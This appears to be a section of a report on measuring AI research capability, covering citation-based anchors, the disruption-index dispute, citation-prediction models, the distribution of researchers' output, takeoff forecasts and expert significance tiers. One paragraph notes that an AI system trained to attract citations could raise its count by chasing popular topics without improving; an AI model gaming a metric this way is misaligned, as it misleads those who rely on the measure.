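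Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*. For 14.75% of papers, they got implausibly large fitness values, above 10. Because the formula takes the exponential of fitness, a value of 10 implies more than 660,000 citations. They concluded that the model predicted long-term citations less well than the short-term count alone did.

*Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), by the model's creators, blames overfitting, which happens when a flexible model fits random variation in a small amount of data. It says that standard statistical methods prevent overfitting, and that the model beats the short-term count even without those methods.

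A later test supports each side in part. Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, tested the model on 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968 that had at least ten citations in their first five years. They fitted it to the first ten years of citations, predicted the total after 50 years, and compared the results with a simple forecast that papers would receive no more citations after year ten. The simple forecast was better for the 36% of papers that had collected their citations fastest, and the model was clearly better for the rest.

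However, the model did badly on the papers that matter most for a capability scale. Reia and Fontanari identified 374 late developers, papers that received only about 7% of their 50-year citations in the first two years. Their citation counts at that point were similar to those of other papers, yet about 60% of them eventually ranked among the most cited tenth of the sample. Even with ten years of data, the model's predictions for this group were wrong by about 40% on average.

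Some papers take much longer to be recognized. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for cases of delayed recognition. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to those in its most-cited year, then measured how far its actual citations fell below the line. A physics paper from 1951, for example, received few citations until 1994 and peaked in 2000. One of the most extreme cases was a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, which took more than a century to become widely cited.

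Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of delays, with no clear boundary between these papers and ordinary ones. Most papers had short delays, so an average over thousands of papers is fairly safe. But physics, chemistry and mathematics had more than their share of the longest delays, and many of the papers became important in a field other than their own. Mathematics supplies most of the current data on AI research, so its slow citations are a serious drawback for this anchor.

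### The disruption index

Citation counts measure how much later work refers to a paper but not how it changed the field. The disruption index is an attempt to measure that change. It counts three groups of later papers: F cite the paper but none of its references, B cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The formula is

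D = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

The disruption index, D, runs from −1 to 1. It is high when later papers cite a paper but not the work it was based on, which suggests that the paper has replaced that work, and low when they cite both. If 10 later papers cite only the new paper, 4 cite both and 6 cite only the earlier work, D is (10 − 4)/20, or 0.3.

The index became famous in 2023, when Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. If the decline is real, a forecaster could ask whether AI is reversing it. But *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced the decline to missing data. When a database has no references for a paper, nothing can be in groups B or R. The formula then becomes F/F, so the paper gets the maximum score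 of 1 once anyone cites it.

A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 such top-scoring papers from the original charts, although the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost disappeared. They also checked 100 top-scoring papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 did have them. Older papers are more likely to have incomplete records, so better record-keeping over time would look like falling disruption. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found no recorded references for 86.7% of papers from 1945 and 31.4% of papers from 2022.

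Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' data were faulty. About 20% of the records they could check were not research. These included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books. When Park and colleagues excluded every paper without references, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical model to their own data, the disruptiveness index fell by 0.082, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel prizewinner's (0.131).

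The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Most papers score close to zero, so a small change in the index can move a paper many percentiles. A trend that looks flat on the critics' chart can therefore be a large decline in Park and colleagues' units. *Nature* published both sides on August 12, 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics had softened their claim. They argued only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline, according to the title their university, VUB (2026), gives for the published comment.

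Other kinds of evidence also support the decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline, including some based on the text of patents or the features of cars and phones. The review is not independent, because Park, Leahey and Funk are among its authors. They also found the studies mainly by looking for work that cited any of four papers on measuring disruption from citations, two of which Funk co-wrote. Still, a gap in citation records can't explain a decline in data that contain no citations.

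The more important problem for a capability scale is that the index depends on how authors write their reference lists. Suppose the paper in the earlier example had cited more previous work. Two of the ten papers in group F might then share a reference with it and move to group B, and group R might grow from 6 to 26. D would fall from 0.3 to 0.05, although the discovery and the number of citations it received had not changed. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) describes Huang and Xie's argument that longer reference lists explain why large teams appear less disruptive. The paper tested several versions of the index, and none met both of its standards.

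*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) criticizes both the idea behind the index and its data. Researchers cite papers for many social reasons, so a pattern of citations doesn't necessarily show that one idea has displaced another. AI results would make the problem worse. If a developer releases a proof as code with no reference list, the proof will get a perfect disruption score as soon as one paper cites it.

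### Predicting citations when a paper appears

If AI could accurately predict citations from a new paper, forecasters wouldn't have to wait for them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues trained a model called Scientific Judge on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same specialty and period. They showed it the papers' titles, abstracts and dates, and rewarded it for choosing the one with more citations.

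A model got credit only if it chose correctly with the papers in both orders, so it couldn't score well by always choosing the first paper. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. The table gives the results for the most accurate version of Scientific Judge and for GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task.

| Field | Scientific Judge, main test | GPT-5.4, main test | Scientific Judge, papers from 2025 |
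|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 83.5% | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Mathematics | 89.7% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| Physics | 81.2% | 77.4% | 83.3% |
| Other fields | 77.4% | 78.4% | 77.0% |
| All | 82.7% | 81.6% | 83.1% |

With 1,000 pairs in the main test, each overall score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the two models are practically level overall. Scientific Judge did equally well on papers from 2025, which were newer than anything in its training set. It also did well when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, so it had learned more than which authors and universities are famous.

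The model did much worse on biology, with an accuracy of 70.6% on 160 pairs of preprints. The training data included neither biology papers nor papers from the website that hosted these preprints. The pairs should have been easier than those in the main test, because the better-cited paper had at least four times as many citations as the other, rather than at least twice as many. So a model that predicts citations well in one field may not do so in another.

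The test also leaves out the hardest comparisons. In the main test, the two papers had to differ by at least 32 citations and by a factor of two, so the results don't show whether the model can separate papers of similar impact. A forecaster would need those comparisons to tell whether this year's AI papers are slightly better than last year's.

The most important omission in Tong and colleagues' method is that it does not model how some papers become influential only later, as they acknowledge. They counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, between about 7 and 19 months after publication. The model was therefore predicting early popularity, which Reia and Fontanari found to be a poor guide to the most cited papers. Mathematics again had the least data, with only 104 suitable pairs even after Tong and colleagues lowered the required gap to 12 citations, compared with 300 each in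 physics and computer science.

Scientific Judge also doesn't check whether a paper is right. Its only input is the title and abstract, so it would give the same rating to a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a false one with the same title and abstract. Its predictions could help someone decide which of a thousand new papers to read first, but they can't replace citations as an anchor because they measure how promising a claim sounds before anyone has tested it.

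### How AI changes what citations measure

Citation counts are a useful anchor only if researchers keep citing in roughly the same way. AI makes it easier to write papers and add references, so the same count may indicate a different level of impact just as forecasters begin to rely on citations.

Publishing more papers can change an existing paper's c/c0 ratio even when nobody changes what they cite. If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year with an average of 6 citations each, a paper with 12 citations has a ratio of 2. If AI tools then help people publish another 1,000 papers that nobody cites, the average falls to 3 and the same paper's ratio rises to 4. Percentiles shift too, with a paper ranked 100th moving from the top 10% to the top 5%. Excluding uncited papers would solve the problem in this example, but not if the additional papers cited one another.

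Longer reference lists inflate raw counts. If the average list grew from 30 references to 45, there would be 50% more citations to share among papers, and an upward trend in citations would not be evidence of better research. Dividing by the field average cancels the increase if it affects all papers in the field equally, but not if the extra references go mainly to certain papers, such as famous ones or those that are free to read online. Wang, Song and Barabási's model would also need a new value for m, which they fixed at 30.

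The reasons papers get cited may change too. A researcher who adds a reference by hand has at least a fair chance of having read the paper. A language model can add dozens in seconds, and it may choose the papers mentioned most often in its training data. GPT-5.4's results in the table suggest that language models can already predict fairly well which papers attract citations. If they favour those papers when they write reference lists, early leads in citations will grow for reasons that have little to do with usefulness.

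AI systems can also learn to pursue citations directly. Tong and colleagues used Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas that would attract many citations. A panel of three language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version in 81.5% of cases. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so we don't know whether the ideas were good. A system trained this way could raise its citation count by choosing popular topics, without becoming better at solving problems.

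Some papers will cite AI results only because an AI produced them. The Riemann proof will appear in many papers about the future of mathematics that use neither the theorem nor the method. Outside events have raised citation counts before. Wang, Song and Barabási note that old papers on superconductivity gained a burst of citations in the 1980s, after physicists discovered materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. To correct for this, someone could read a random sample of the papers that cite an AI result and count only those that use it.

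Research on AI and machine learning shows how hard such shifts are to interpret. Wu and colleagues' inventory includes evidence that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, and that economics papers related to machine learning did so after 2010. It also includes Cao and Cai (2026), who found that AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades. These results could reflect real differences between papers and patents, or differences in how scientists and patent lawyers choose references.

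The same inventory describes a 2025 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who followed 143,000 AI researchers. After researchers moved from universities to companies, their papers became less cited and less disruptive the longer they stayed. This probably doesn't mean they became worse scientists, since companies may have asked them to do work that is useful to the business but less interesting to other academics. Because companies also build the leading AI systems, citations could understate what those systems contribute inside companies and overstate the results that companies publicise.

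### When citations are a usable anchor

Citations work best for comparing large groups of papers in the same field several years after publication. A forecaster could take all the papers published in one year for which AI did a substantial part of the research, and compare them with other papers in the same specialty. The simplest measure would be the share of AI papers that rank among the most cited 10% in their specialty. If AI papers were no different from the others, that share would be about 10%.

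The precision of this comparison depends on the number of papers. With 20 AI papers, the standard error of a 10% share is 6.7 percentage points, so even a true share of 20% would be hard to distinguish from 10%. With OpenAI's 377 results, the standard error would be about 1.5 points if the results were independent and each had its own paper. Related results tend to have similar impact, so the real error would probably be larger.

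Waiting five years may be enough. Waltman and colleagues found that differences between fields were only slightly larger with a five-year citation window than with a ten-year one, but much larger with a three-year window. Even so, five-year citation counts for papers from 2026 would not be available until 2031, when the AI systems that helped write those papers will be long out of date. A forecaster could still use the counts to check earlier judgements about those systems, such as expert ratings made in 2026.

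A citation count is weak evidence about a single result even after several years, because the paper may gain recognition late or owe its citations to publicity. Recent results have almost no citations to count. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) presents a model for estimating later citations, but the model requires the journal's impact factor (the average number of citations to its recent papers) and some early citations. It can't be used for a proof that a company released as code last week, because the proof has no journal and no citations yet.

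Comparisons across fields are somewhat safer, but c/c0 measures only how a paper did relative to its neighbours. If AI papers had an average ratio of 3 in mathematics and 2 in biology, we could not conclude that AI was better at mathematics. The AI papers in biology might have had stronger competition, or mathematicians might have been more curious about AI. Neither figure would show how much of the work the AI did, so that would have to be recorded separately for each paper.

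## Using the unequal output of human researchers as an anchor

Forecasters who can't wait for citations often compare AI systems with people instead. They predict when AI will be "as good as the median researcher" or "as good as a top 1% researcher". The distance between these two levels on a scale is uncertain, because research output is heavy-tailed and nobody knows exactly how heavy the tail is. Depending on the assumption, a top 1% researcher may have the output of three median researchers or of more than thirty.

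### What "as good as a top 1% researcher" means

Which researchers are in the top 1% depends on who else is in the group. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) draws on the records of 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. Its main results cover only the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with ten or more papers and at least one every five years. The top 1% is about 2,370 people in the full list but 29 in the smaller group, where even the median member has had an unusually long career.

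A percentile is also only a rank, so it doesn't show whether an AI system does twice as well as the median researcher or twenty times as well. Forecasters need that multiple to estimate how much a thousand copies of the system would speed up science, and they can get it only from the full distribution of researchers' output.

One advantage of using human researchers as an anchor is that their output changes slowly. *Productivity of a Scientist* describes an analysis of 53 million authors and nearly 90 million papers, which found that individual publication rates had stayed quite stable over the past century. AI tools will probably end that stability. Forecasters should therefore compare AI with researchers from before the tools became common, because otherwise AI will raise the standard it has to meet.

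### Why a few people produce so much

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers per author in chemistry and physics. He found that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

Distributions of this kind are power laws. A power law has a tail exponent of a if the share of people above a level x falls as 1/xᵃ. Under Lotka's law, the number of authors with at least n papers falls as about 1/n, so the tail exponent is 1. (The 2 in his formula applies to authors with exactly n papers.) With an exponent that low, the average keeps rising as the sample grows instead of converging. But Lotka's own data may not follow the law at the top. Zener (1970) replotted them, found that they quickly departed from the power-law line, and compared them with a lognormal distribution.

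A lognormal distribution is what one would expect if research requires several abilities that multiply together. The best-known argument for this came from one of the inventors of the transistor. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, reported that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* lists the eight abilities in his explanation:

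- thinking of a good problem
- working on it
- recognising a worthwhile result
- deciding when to stop and write it up
- writing adequately
- profiting from criticism
- submitting the paper to a journal
- persisting with the changes that the journal wants

A paper has to get through every step, so the abilities multiply. Someone who is 50% better than average at all eight steps will produce about 25 times (1.5⁸) the average output.

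Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so the logarithm of output follows one and output is lognormal. The log standard deviation is the width of that curve. If each of the eight abilities has a log standard deviation of 0.35, the log standard deviation of output is 0.35 × √8, or about 1. A researcher at the 99th percentile then produces ten times as much as the median researcher, despite being only about 34% better at each step.

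The same arithmetic makes it hard to rank AI systems against human researchers. A system that is 50% better than average at seven of the steps but has only a twentieth of the average ability to think of a good problem would produce 0.85 times the average output. If a person with average ability chose the problems, the output would rise to 17 times the average. *Leaky Pipelines* points out that improving several stages of such a process turns the remaining ones into a severe bottleneck. A comparison with human researchers therefore means little unless readers know which steps people did for the AI.

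### Separating ability from luck

Shockley counted papers, but some papers matter far more than others. Sinatra and colleagues proposed a simple model of why:

impact = Q × p

Impact is a paper's citations after ten years. The value p is the potential of the idea, which the model treats as luck and draws from the same distribution for every scientist. Q is a fixed property of the scientist that multiplies the potential of every idea.

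Sinatra and colleagues arrived at this model after the surprising finding that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any one in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, whereas John Fenn won one for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. Physicists tend to have their biggest success in the first 20 years of their careers, but Sinatra and colleagues could explain this entirely by how many papers physicists wrote each year.

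Sinatra and colleagues rejected the idea that successful scientists simply publish more papers, each with the same chance of success. The most cited papers came from people whose other papers also did well, which equal chances can't explain. The researchers then fitted the model with Q, the factor specific to each scientist, and found variances of 0.21 for log Q and 0.93 for log luck. For a single paper by a random physicist in the group, the author therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in log citations, and luck for the rest.

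From these variances, we can calculate how far a top 1% physicist is above the median. A physicist at the 99th percentile of Q gets about 2.9 times as many citations from the same idea as the median physicist. A physicist at the 99th percentile for number of papers publishes 3.8 times as many as the median. For Q multiplied by the number of papers, which roughly tracks total citations, the ratio is about 7. All three are fair descriptions of "top 1%", but the largest ratio is more than twice the smallest.

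Q was also stable over a career. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers each. For 95.1% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. Ranking scientists by Q also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking by total citations, and ranking by number of papers worked worst.

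An AI system could have a Q too, but measuring it would take many papers. With n papers, the standard error of log Q is about 0.96/√n, or 0.22 for 20 papers. A system with the median Q could then appear to be anywhere from the 18th to the 82nd percentile of physicists.

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) challenges the Q model's idea of fixed talent, arguing that a constant Q explains differences between scientists but not how impact changes during one career. Its alternative model, in which people have periods of unusually good work, reproduces all the Q model's predictions about differences between scientists. This objection matters little for AI because a released AI model usually stays the same until its developer replaces it.

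A more serious objection is that Q may measure fame. According to *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), studies of copied misprints suggest that authors take about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. The original model of random copying could not produce scientists who succeed repeatedly, but the paper shows that an upgraded version can. Since both this model and the Q model fit the same data, it is hard to tell which is right without evidence other than citations. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fitted the Q model to careers outside science and got consistent results, so the pattern isn't peculiar to scientists. This doesn't rule out copying, because people can copy one another's preferences in other creative fields too.

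Whatever Q is, the model separates variation in outcomes from predictable differences between people. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reviewed academic research on predictable differences and concluded that they can be very important but that people often oversell them. In Sinatra and colleagues' data, a top 1% paper has about 12 times the citations of a median paper, while a top 1% physicist has only 2.9 times the median Q. Using the spread in citations per paper to estimate the spread in talent would therefore exaggerate the gap about fourfold.

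### How the assumed tail sets the scale

The table gives output at different ranks as a multiple of the median. The narrowest lognormal has the spread of Q, and the other distributions are examples.

| Distribution | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 0.46 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | 10 | 22 | 41 | 116 |
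| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1.5 | 33 | 103 | 265 | 1,250 |
| Power law, tail exponent 2 | 7 | 22 | 71 | 707 |

An AI system's rank among human researchers depends on how much the researchers' output varies. Suppose a system produces 33 times as much as the median researcher. If the log standard deviation of researchers' output is 1.5, the system is at the edge of the top 1%. If it is 1, only about one researcher in 4,000 does as well. If it is 0.46, the system is far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

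"Average" is also ambiguous when the tail is heavy, because the mean can be far above the median. In a lognormal distribution, the mean is 1.65 times the median when the log standard deviation is 1, and 3.1 times when it is 1.5. An AI system that matches the mean researcher is therefore well above most researchers.

The choice between a lognormal and a power law matters most for systems beyond the human range. In the table, the lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1 and the power law give almost the same value at the top 0.1%, but at one in a million the power law's value is six times higher. Forecasters who extend the human distribution to superhuman researchers rely on the part of the curve where the two differ most and where there are the fewest people to check it against.

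### Testing a lognormal against a power law

A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and for a long time researchers fitted that line by eye or by least squares. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that least-squares fitting can give substantially wrong exponents and does not show whether the data follow a power law, and they proposed a more careful procedure.

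It starts by choosing a lower limit, because real data rarely follow a power law over their whole range. The analyst tries different limits and keeps the one above which the fitted curve is closest to the data. For the n values above the limit, the estimated tail exponent is

a = n / Σ ln(x/x_min)

where x_min is the limit and the sum covers every value above it. The standard error is about a/√n. Next, the analyst generates many artificial datasets from the fitted power law. If the real data fit worse than nearly all of them, the power law is probably wrong. If the power law survives, a likelihood ratio test compares how probable the data are under the power law and under an alternative such as the lognormal.

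The last test is often inconclusive because few people are far enough out in the tail. If 10,000 researchers had lognormal output with a log standard deviation of 1, a power law fitted to the top 1% (100 people) would have an exponent of about 3.0, with a standard error of 0.3. A true power law would have the same exponent further up, but a lognormal tail gets steeper, so a fit to the top 0.1% would give about 3.6. That fit would use only ten people, however, and its standard error would be 1.1. The difference would reach two standard errors only with about 130,000 researchers.

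Real data are also hard to fit. *Power-law distributions, the h-index, and Google Scholar (GS) citations* (2014) describes a study of nanoscience collaboration in which Milojević had trouble fitting a power law over the full range and found large fluctuations at the extreme end. Records of AI research are smaller still. The top 1% of OpenAI's 377 results, for example, is only about four results. Until there are far more data, a forecaster should calculate the answer under both distributions and report the difference as part of the uncertainty.

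### Why more attempts look like more talent

AI systems can attempt far more problems than people can, and people usually judge them by their best results. The best of many attempts is high even when the typical attempt is ordinary. If the quality of results is lognormal with a log standard deviation of σ, the best of N independent attempts will be roughly

median × exp(σ × z)

Here z is the level on a standard bell curve that one draw in N exceeds, which is 2.33 for 100 attempts and 3.72 for 10,000. When σ is 1, the best of 100 attempts is about 10 times the median, and the best of 10,000 is about 41 times the median. Under a power law, the best result grows in proportion to N^(1/a). A hundredfold increase in attempts makes the best result 10 times better when the tail exponent a is 2, and 100 times better under Lotka's exponent of 1.

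The system's ability is the same in all of these cases. A system whose attempts were exactly as good as the median mathematician's would be expected, after 10,000 tries, to produce a result 41 times as important as that mathematician's typical result. A news report that AI had produced such a result would sound like evidence of extraordinary talent.

Sinatra and colleagues concluded that writing more papers does little for a scientist with a low Q. By their estimate, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 needs at least 100 papers for the best one to reach 30 citations, and doubling the number of papers adds only seven citations. A physicist with a Q of 10 would reach 250 citations with 100 papers. The conclusion is reasonable for people, who can perhaps double their output. An AI system might increase its output a hundredfold, and the conclusion would then no longer hold. In the same model, going from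 100 papers to 10,000 multiplies the citations of the best paper by about 3.8. A median physicist would have to move into roughly the top 0.2% in ability to get the same improvement.

The simplest correction is to compare typical results, or the share of attempts that reach a fixed standard, because neither rises with the number of attempts alone. If only the best result is known, a forecaster can divide it by the multiple expected for that number of attempts. This requires a record of every attempt, including failures, and assumes that attempts are independent. Ten thousand runs of one model on similar problems may all miss the same idea, so they count as fewer than 10,000 independent draws and the expected multiple is lower.

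The number of attempts still matters for predicting what AI will contribute to science. A company that can run 10,000 ordinary attempts and identify the best one gets a better result than a company that can run 100. But this improvement comes from spending more money, and a capability scale should be able to distinguish a larger budget from a better researcher.

### Research taste in takeoff forecasts

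Some forecasters already use the distribution of human researchers to predict how fast AI will improve itself. The most explicit example is the AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its central quantity is research taste, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI can write all the code, a company's main constraint is computing power for experiments, so progress depends on how much the company learns from each experiment.

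In the model, human research taste follows a lognormal distribution. In the 2025 version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, which implies a log standard deviation of 0.42. AI's taste rises by a certain number of standard deviations for each increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for software improvements), and it keeps rising past the level of the best humans. At nine standard deviations above the median, an AI would have about 45 times the median taste, although the model also sets an upper limit.

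In the most extreme outcome, a "taste-only singularity", better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the median parameters in December 2025, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, so there was no singularity, but one did occur in 38% of the simulations.

This result is sensitive to the assumed ratio between top and median researchers. In the model, taste grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of that ratio, and this rate would have to be about 26% higher for doublings to speed up in the median case. The logarithm of 3.7 is 1.31, and raising it by 26% gives 1.65, which is the logarithm of 5.2. Assuming that top researchers are 5.2 times as good as median ones, instead of 3.7 times, is therefore enough to make doublings speed up rather than slow down.

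The evidence for the ratio is thin. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some parameters come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. A survey with 12 responses gave some support for the lognormal shape. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Eli Lifland raised the ratio from 3.7 to 4, Brendan Halstead chose 4.35, and Daniel Kokotajlo kept 4. They disagree more about how quickly AI moves up the distribution, with slopes of 2.3, 2.69 and 3.

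The top 0.1% of physicists in Sinatra and colleagues' data have about 4.1 times the median Q, which is in the same range, possibly by coincidence. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Q describes citations per paper among physicists with long careers, while research taste describes value per experiment at an AI company.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of research taste directly, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. AI models and 24 human experts chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for up to 40 hours on one GPU. A model that reaches the best expert's score with half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

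When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and the trend depends heavily on the choice of measure. When they ignored computing time and compared only final scores, the models' results relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

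Converting the multiplier into a human percentile also requires assuming a distribution. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with the best of about three experts on each task, who is typically at about the 79th percentile. If the top-to-median ratio is 4, Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 puts it at about the 99.6th percentile of experts, with an interval from the 87th percentile to a level that one expert in 50,000 would reach. If the log standard deviation is 1, the same multiplier puts it at only the 95th percentile.

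Davidson and Houlden's model of a software intelligence explosion uses a different unit, converting better researchers into an equivalent number of additional researchers working in parallel. Davidson's median parameters imply that ten times as much effective compute makes research four times as fast. Davidson also calculated a speedup of 2.2 times from a survey of researchers at AI companies and a separate estimate of the compute needed to move from a weaker expert to a stronger one. After two tenfold increases in effective compute, research would be 16 times as fast by the first estimate and about 5 times as fast by the second.

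The comparison group also matters. The survey's answers implied that a laboratory made up only of top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one made up only of median researchers, but only 2.5 times as fast as a real laboratory, which already employs some top researchers.

Estimates based on pay can understate or overstate the differences in researchers' output. Shockley observed that the best researchers earned only 50% to 100% more than the average while producing at least ten times as much. Today, according to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the most sought-after AI researchers earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues and perhaps a hundred times as much as an average postdoc. Epoch AI argues that small differences in quality could produce these gaps, because an improvement to a model reaches every user at once and two good researchers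 can't replace one excellent one when there is only enough computing power for a few experiments. It also says it knows of no good way to quantify researcher quality.

### Resources, position and cumulative advantage

The main objection to this anchor is that human output reflects much more than ability. A professor with a large laboratory, good students and a famous name will publish more than an equally able colleague without them. Early success also attracts money and collaborators, which make later success more likely. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect.

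Cumulative advantage can produce the whole distribution without any differences in talent. Suppose every researcher starts equal and each year's output is the previous year's multiplied by a random factor with a log standard deviation of 0.2, or roughly 20% up or down. After 25 years, output has a log standard deviation of 0.2 × √25 = 1. The top 1% now produce ten times as much as the median, exactly as they would if eight unequal abilities multiplied together, so no test of the curve's shape can distinguish between the two explanations.

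An AI system that produces as much as a top 1% professor has matched what that professor produces with the help of a laboratory, a budget and a reputation. The comparison is fair for predicting output, but it is a poor test of whether the AI thinks as well as the professor, whose own ability may be much closer to the median than the output suggests.

Sinatra and colleagues' checks answer the objection only in part. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors and recalculated the results without individual collaborators, and Q changed little. They also compared scientists from the same decade and the same area of physics, and the best paper still fell at random among a scientist's papers. But they could not explain why Q differs between people, and they say the effects of education and institution remain unknown. The stability of Q doesn't settle the matter, because someone who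 spends a whole career at a rich university has a stable advantage. Their data also leave out people who quit early, and physicists whose first papers did well were somewhat more likely to remain in academia.

Experiments can do better by giving everyone the same resources. In TasteVal, every expert had the same processor, time limit and coding agent, and a famous name could not raise anyone's score. Any differences between experts on a task must therefore come from knowledge, choice of experiments or luck. With about three experts per task, the study is far too small to observe a top 1% researcher, but its design could provide the estimate that forecasters lack. Each expert would need to attempt several tasks so that an analyst could separate lasting differences in skill from luck on one task, as the Q model does for papers. A few hundred such attempts would be a better basis for estimating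 the top-to-median ratio than any count of publications.

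## Asking experts to rate significance

A significance rating is an expert's judgement of how much a result in their field matters. Experts can rate a new proof within days, before it has had time to gather citations. They can also rate a single result, which neither citations nor the distribution of human output handles well. But ratings are opinions, so they can anchor a scale only if experts roughly agree with one another and don't change their ratings much over time.

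### Two sets of tiers

In February 2026, Google DeepMind published *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a paper about Aletheia, an AI agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. The paper proposes five levels of mathematical significance, kept coarse to avoid arguments, and rates significance separately from how much of the work the AI did.

*FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems, is separate from its FrontierMath test and has four tiers. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the tiers depend mainly on who would take note of a solution. The table puts roughly matching tiers side by side.

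| Google DeepMind's levels | Epoch AI's tiers |
|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty: fit for an olympiad or a doctoral exercise | None |
| 1, minor novelty: new, but too slight for a research paper | None |
| 2, publication grade: publishable in a reputable research journal | Moderately interesting: at least ten years old, tried by two or more independent teams, and linked to broader questions |
| 2, publication grade (continued) | Solid result: typical of what a strong researcher would be happy to work on, but of little interest outside the subfield |
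| 3, major advance: published in one of the five leading general journals | Major advance: the median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would probably learn the outline of the solution |
| 4, landmark breakthrough: important to a whole generation | Breakthrough: the median mathematician in any area would want to know, and it could be among the year's best results |

The top tiers differ most. Several results in a single year could count as breakthroughs on Epoch AI's scale, whereas Feng and colleagues' examples of a landmark are the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture. Epoch AI makes finer distinctions in the middle tiers. Feng and colleagues made Level 2 wide enough to include the vast majority of professional papers because they did not want to rank human mathematicians' work. As a result, an AI system could improve from writing barely publishable papers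 to writing very influential ones without leaving Level 2.

Definitions of significance are easiest to apply when they describe what a particular kind of person would do. For example, raters can picture whether a typical number theorist would decide to read about a proof, and a survey of number theorists could check their answer. There is no similar way to check whether a proof is "important". Google DeepMind's journal test is easy to check once a paper is published, but peer review in mathematics often takes more than a year, and a company may never submit its proof to a journal.

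Raters also need a rule for borderline cases. When Epoch AI could not decide between tiers, it chose the lower one, because it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after someone had solved it. The rule makes ratings more consistent but biases them downwards, so a forecaster should not compare them with ratings from a system without such a rule.

Worked examples help too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* launch post gave one problem for each tier, and its example of a breakthrough was an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by passing the string through itself once.

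### One result under both systems

The launch post's example of a major advance was solving the inverse Galois problem for M23, which means finding a polynomial whose roots have that group of symmetries. M23 was the last of the sporadic simple groups, a family of exceptional groups, for which nobody had found such a polynomial. In August 2026, Epoch AI recorded that Huang and colleagues had solved the problem with help from AI, and that the team found it hard to separate the AI's contribution from its own.

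Under Epoch AI's system, the result is a major advance, a rating made in January, before anyone had solved the problem. Under Google DeepMind's system, it is Level 3 if one of the five leading journals publishes it and Level 2 otherwise. It does not seem to belong at Level 4 with Fermat's Last Theorem. The two systems probably agree, but a forecaster using Google DeepMind's levels would have to wait for the referees' decision or guess it.

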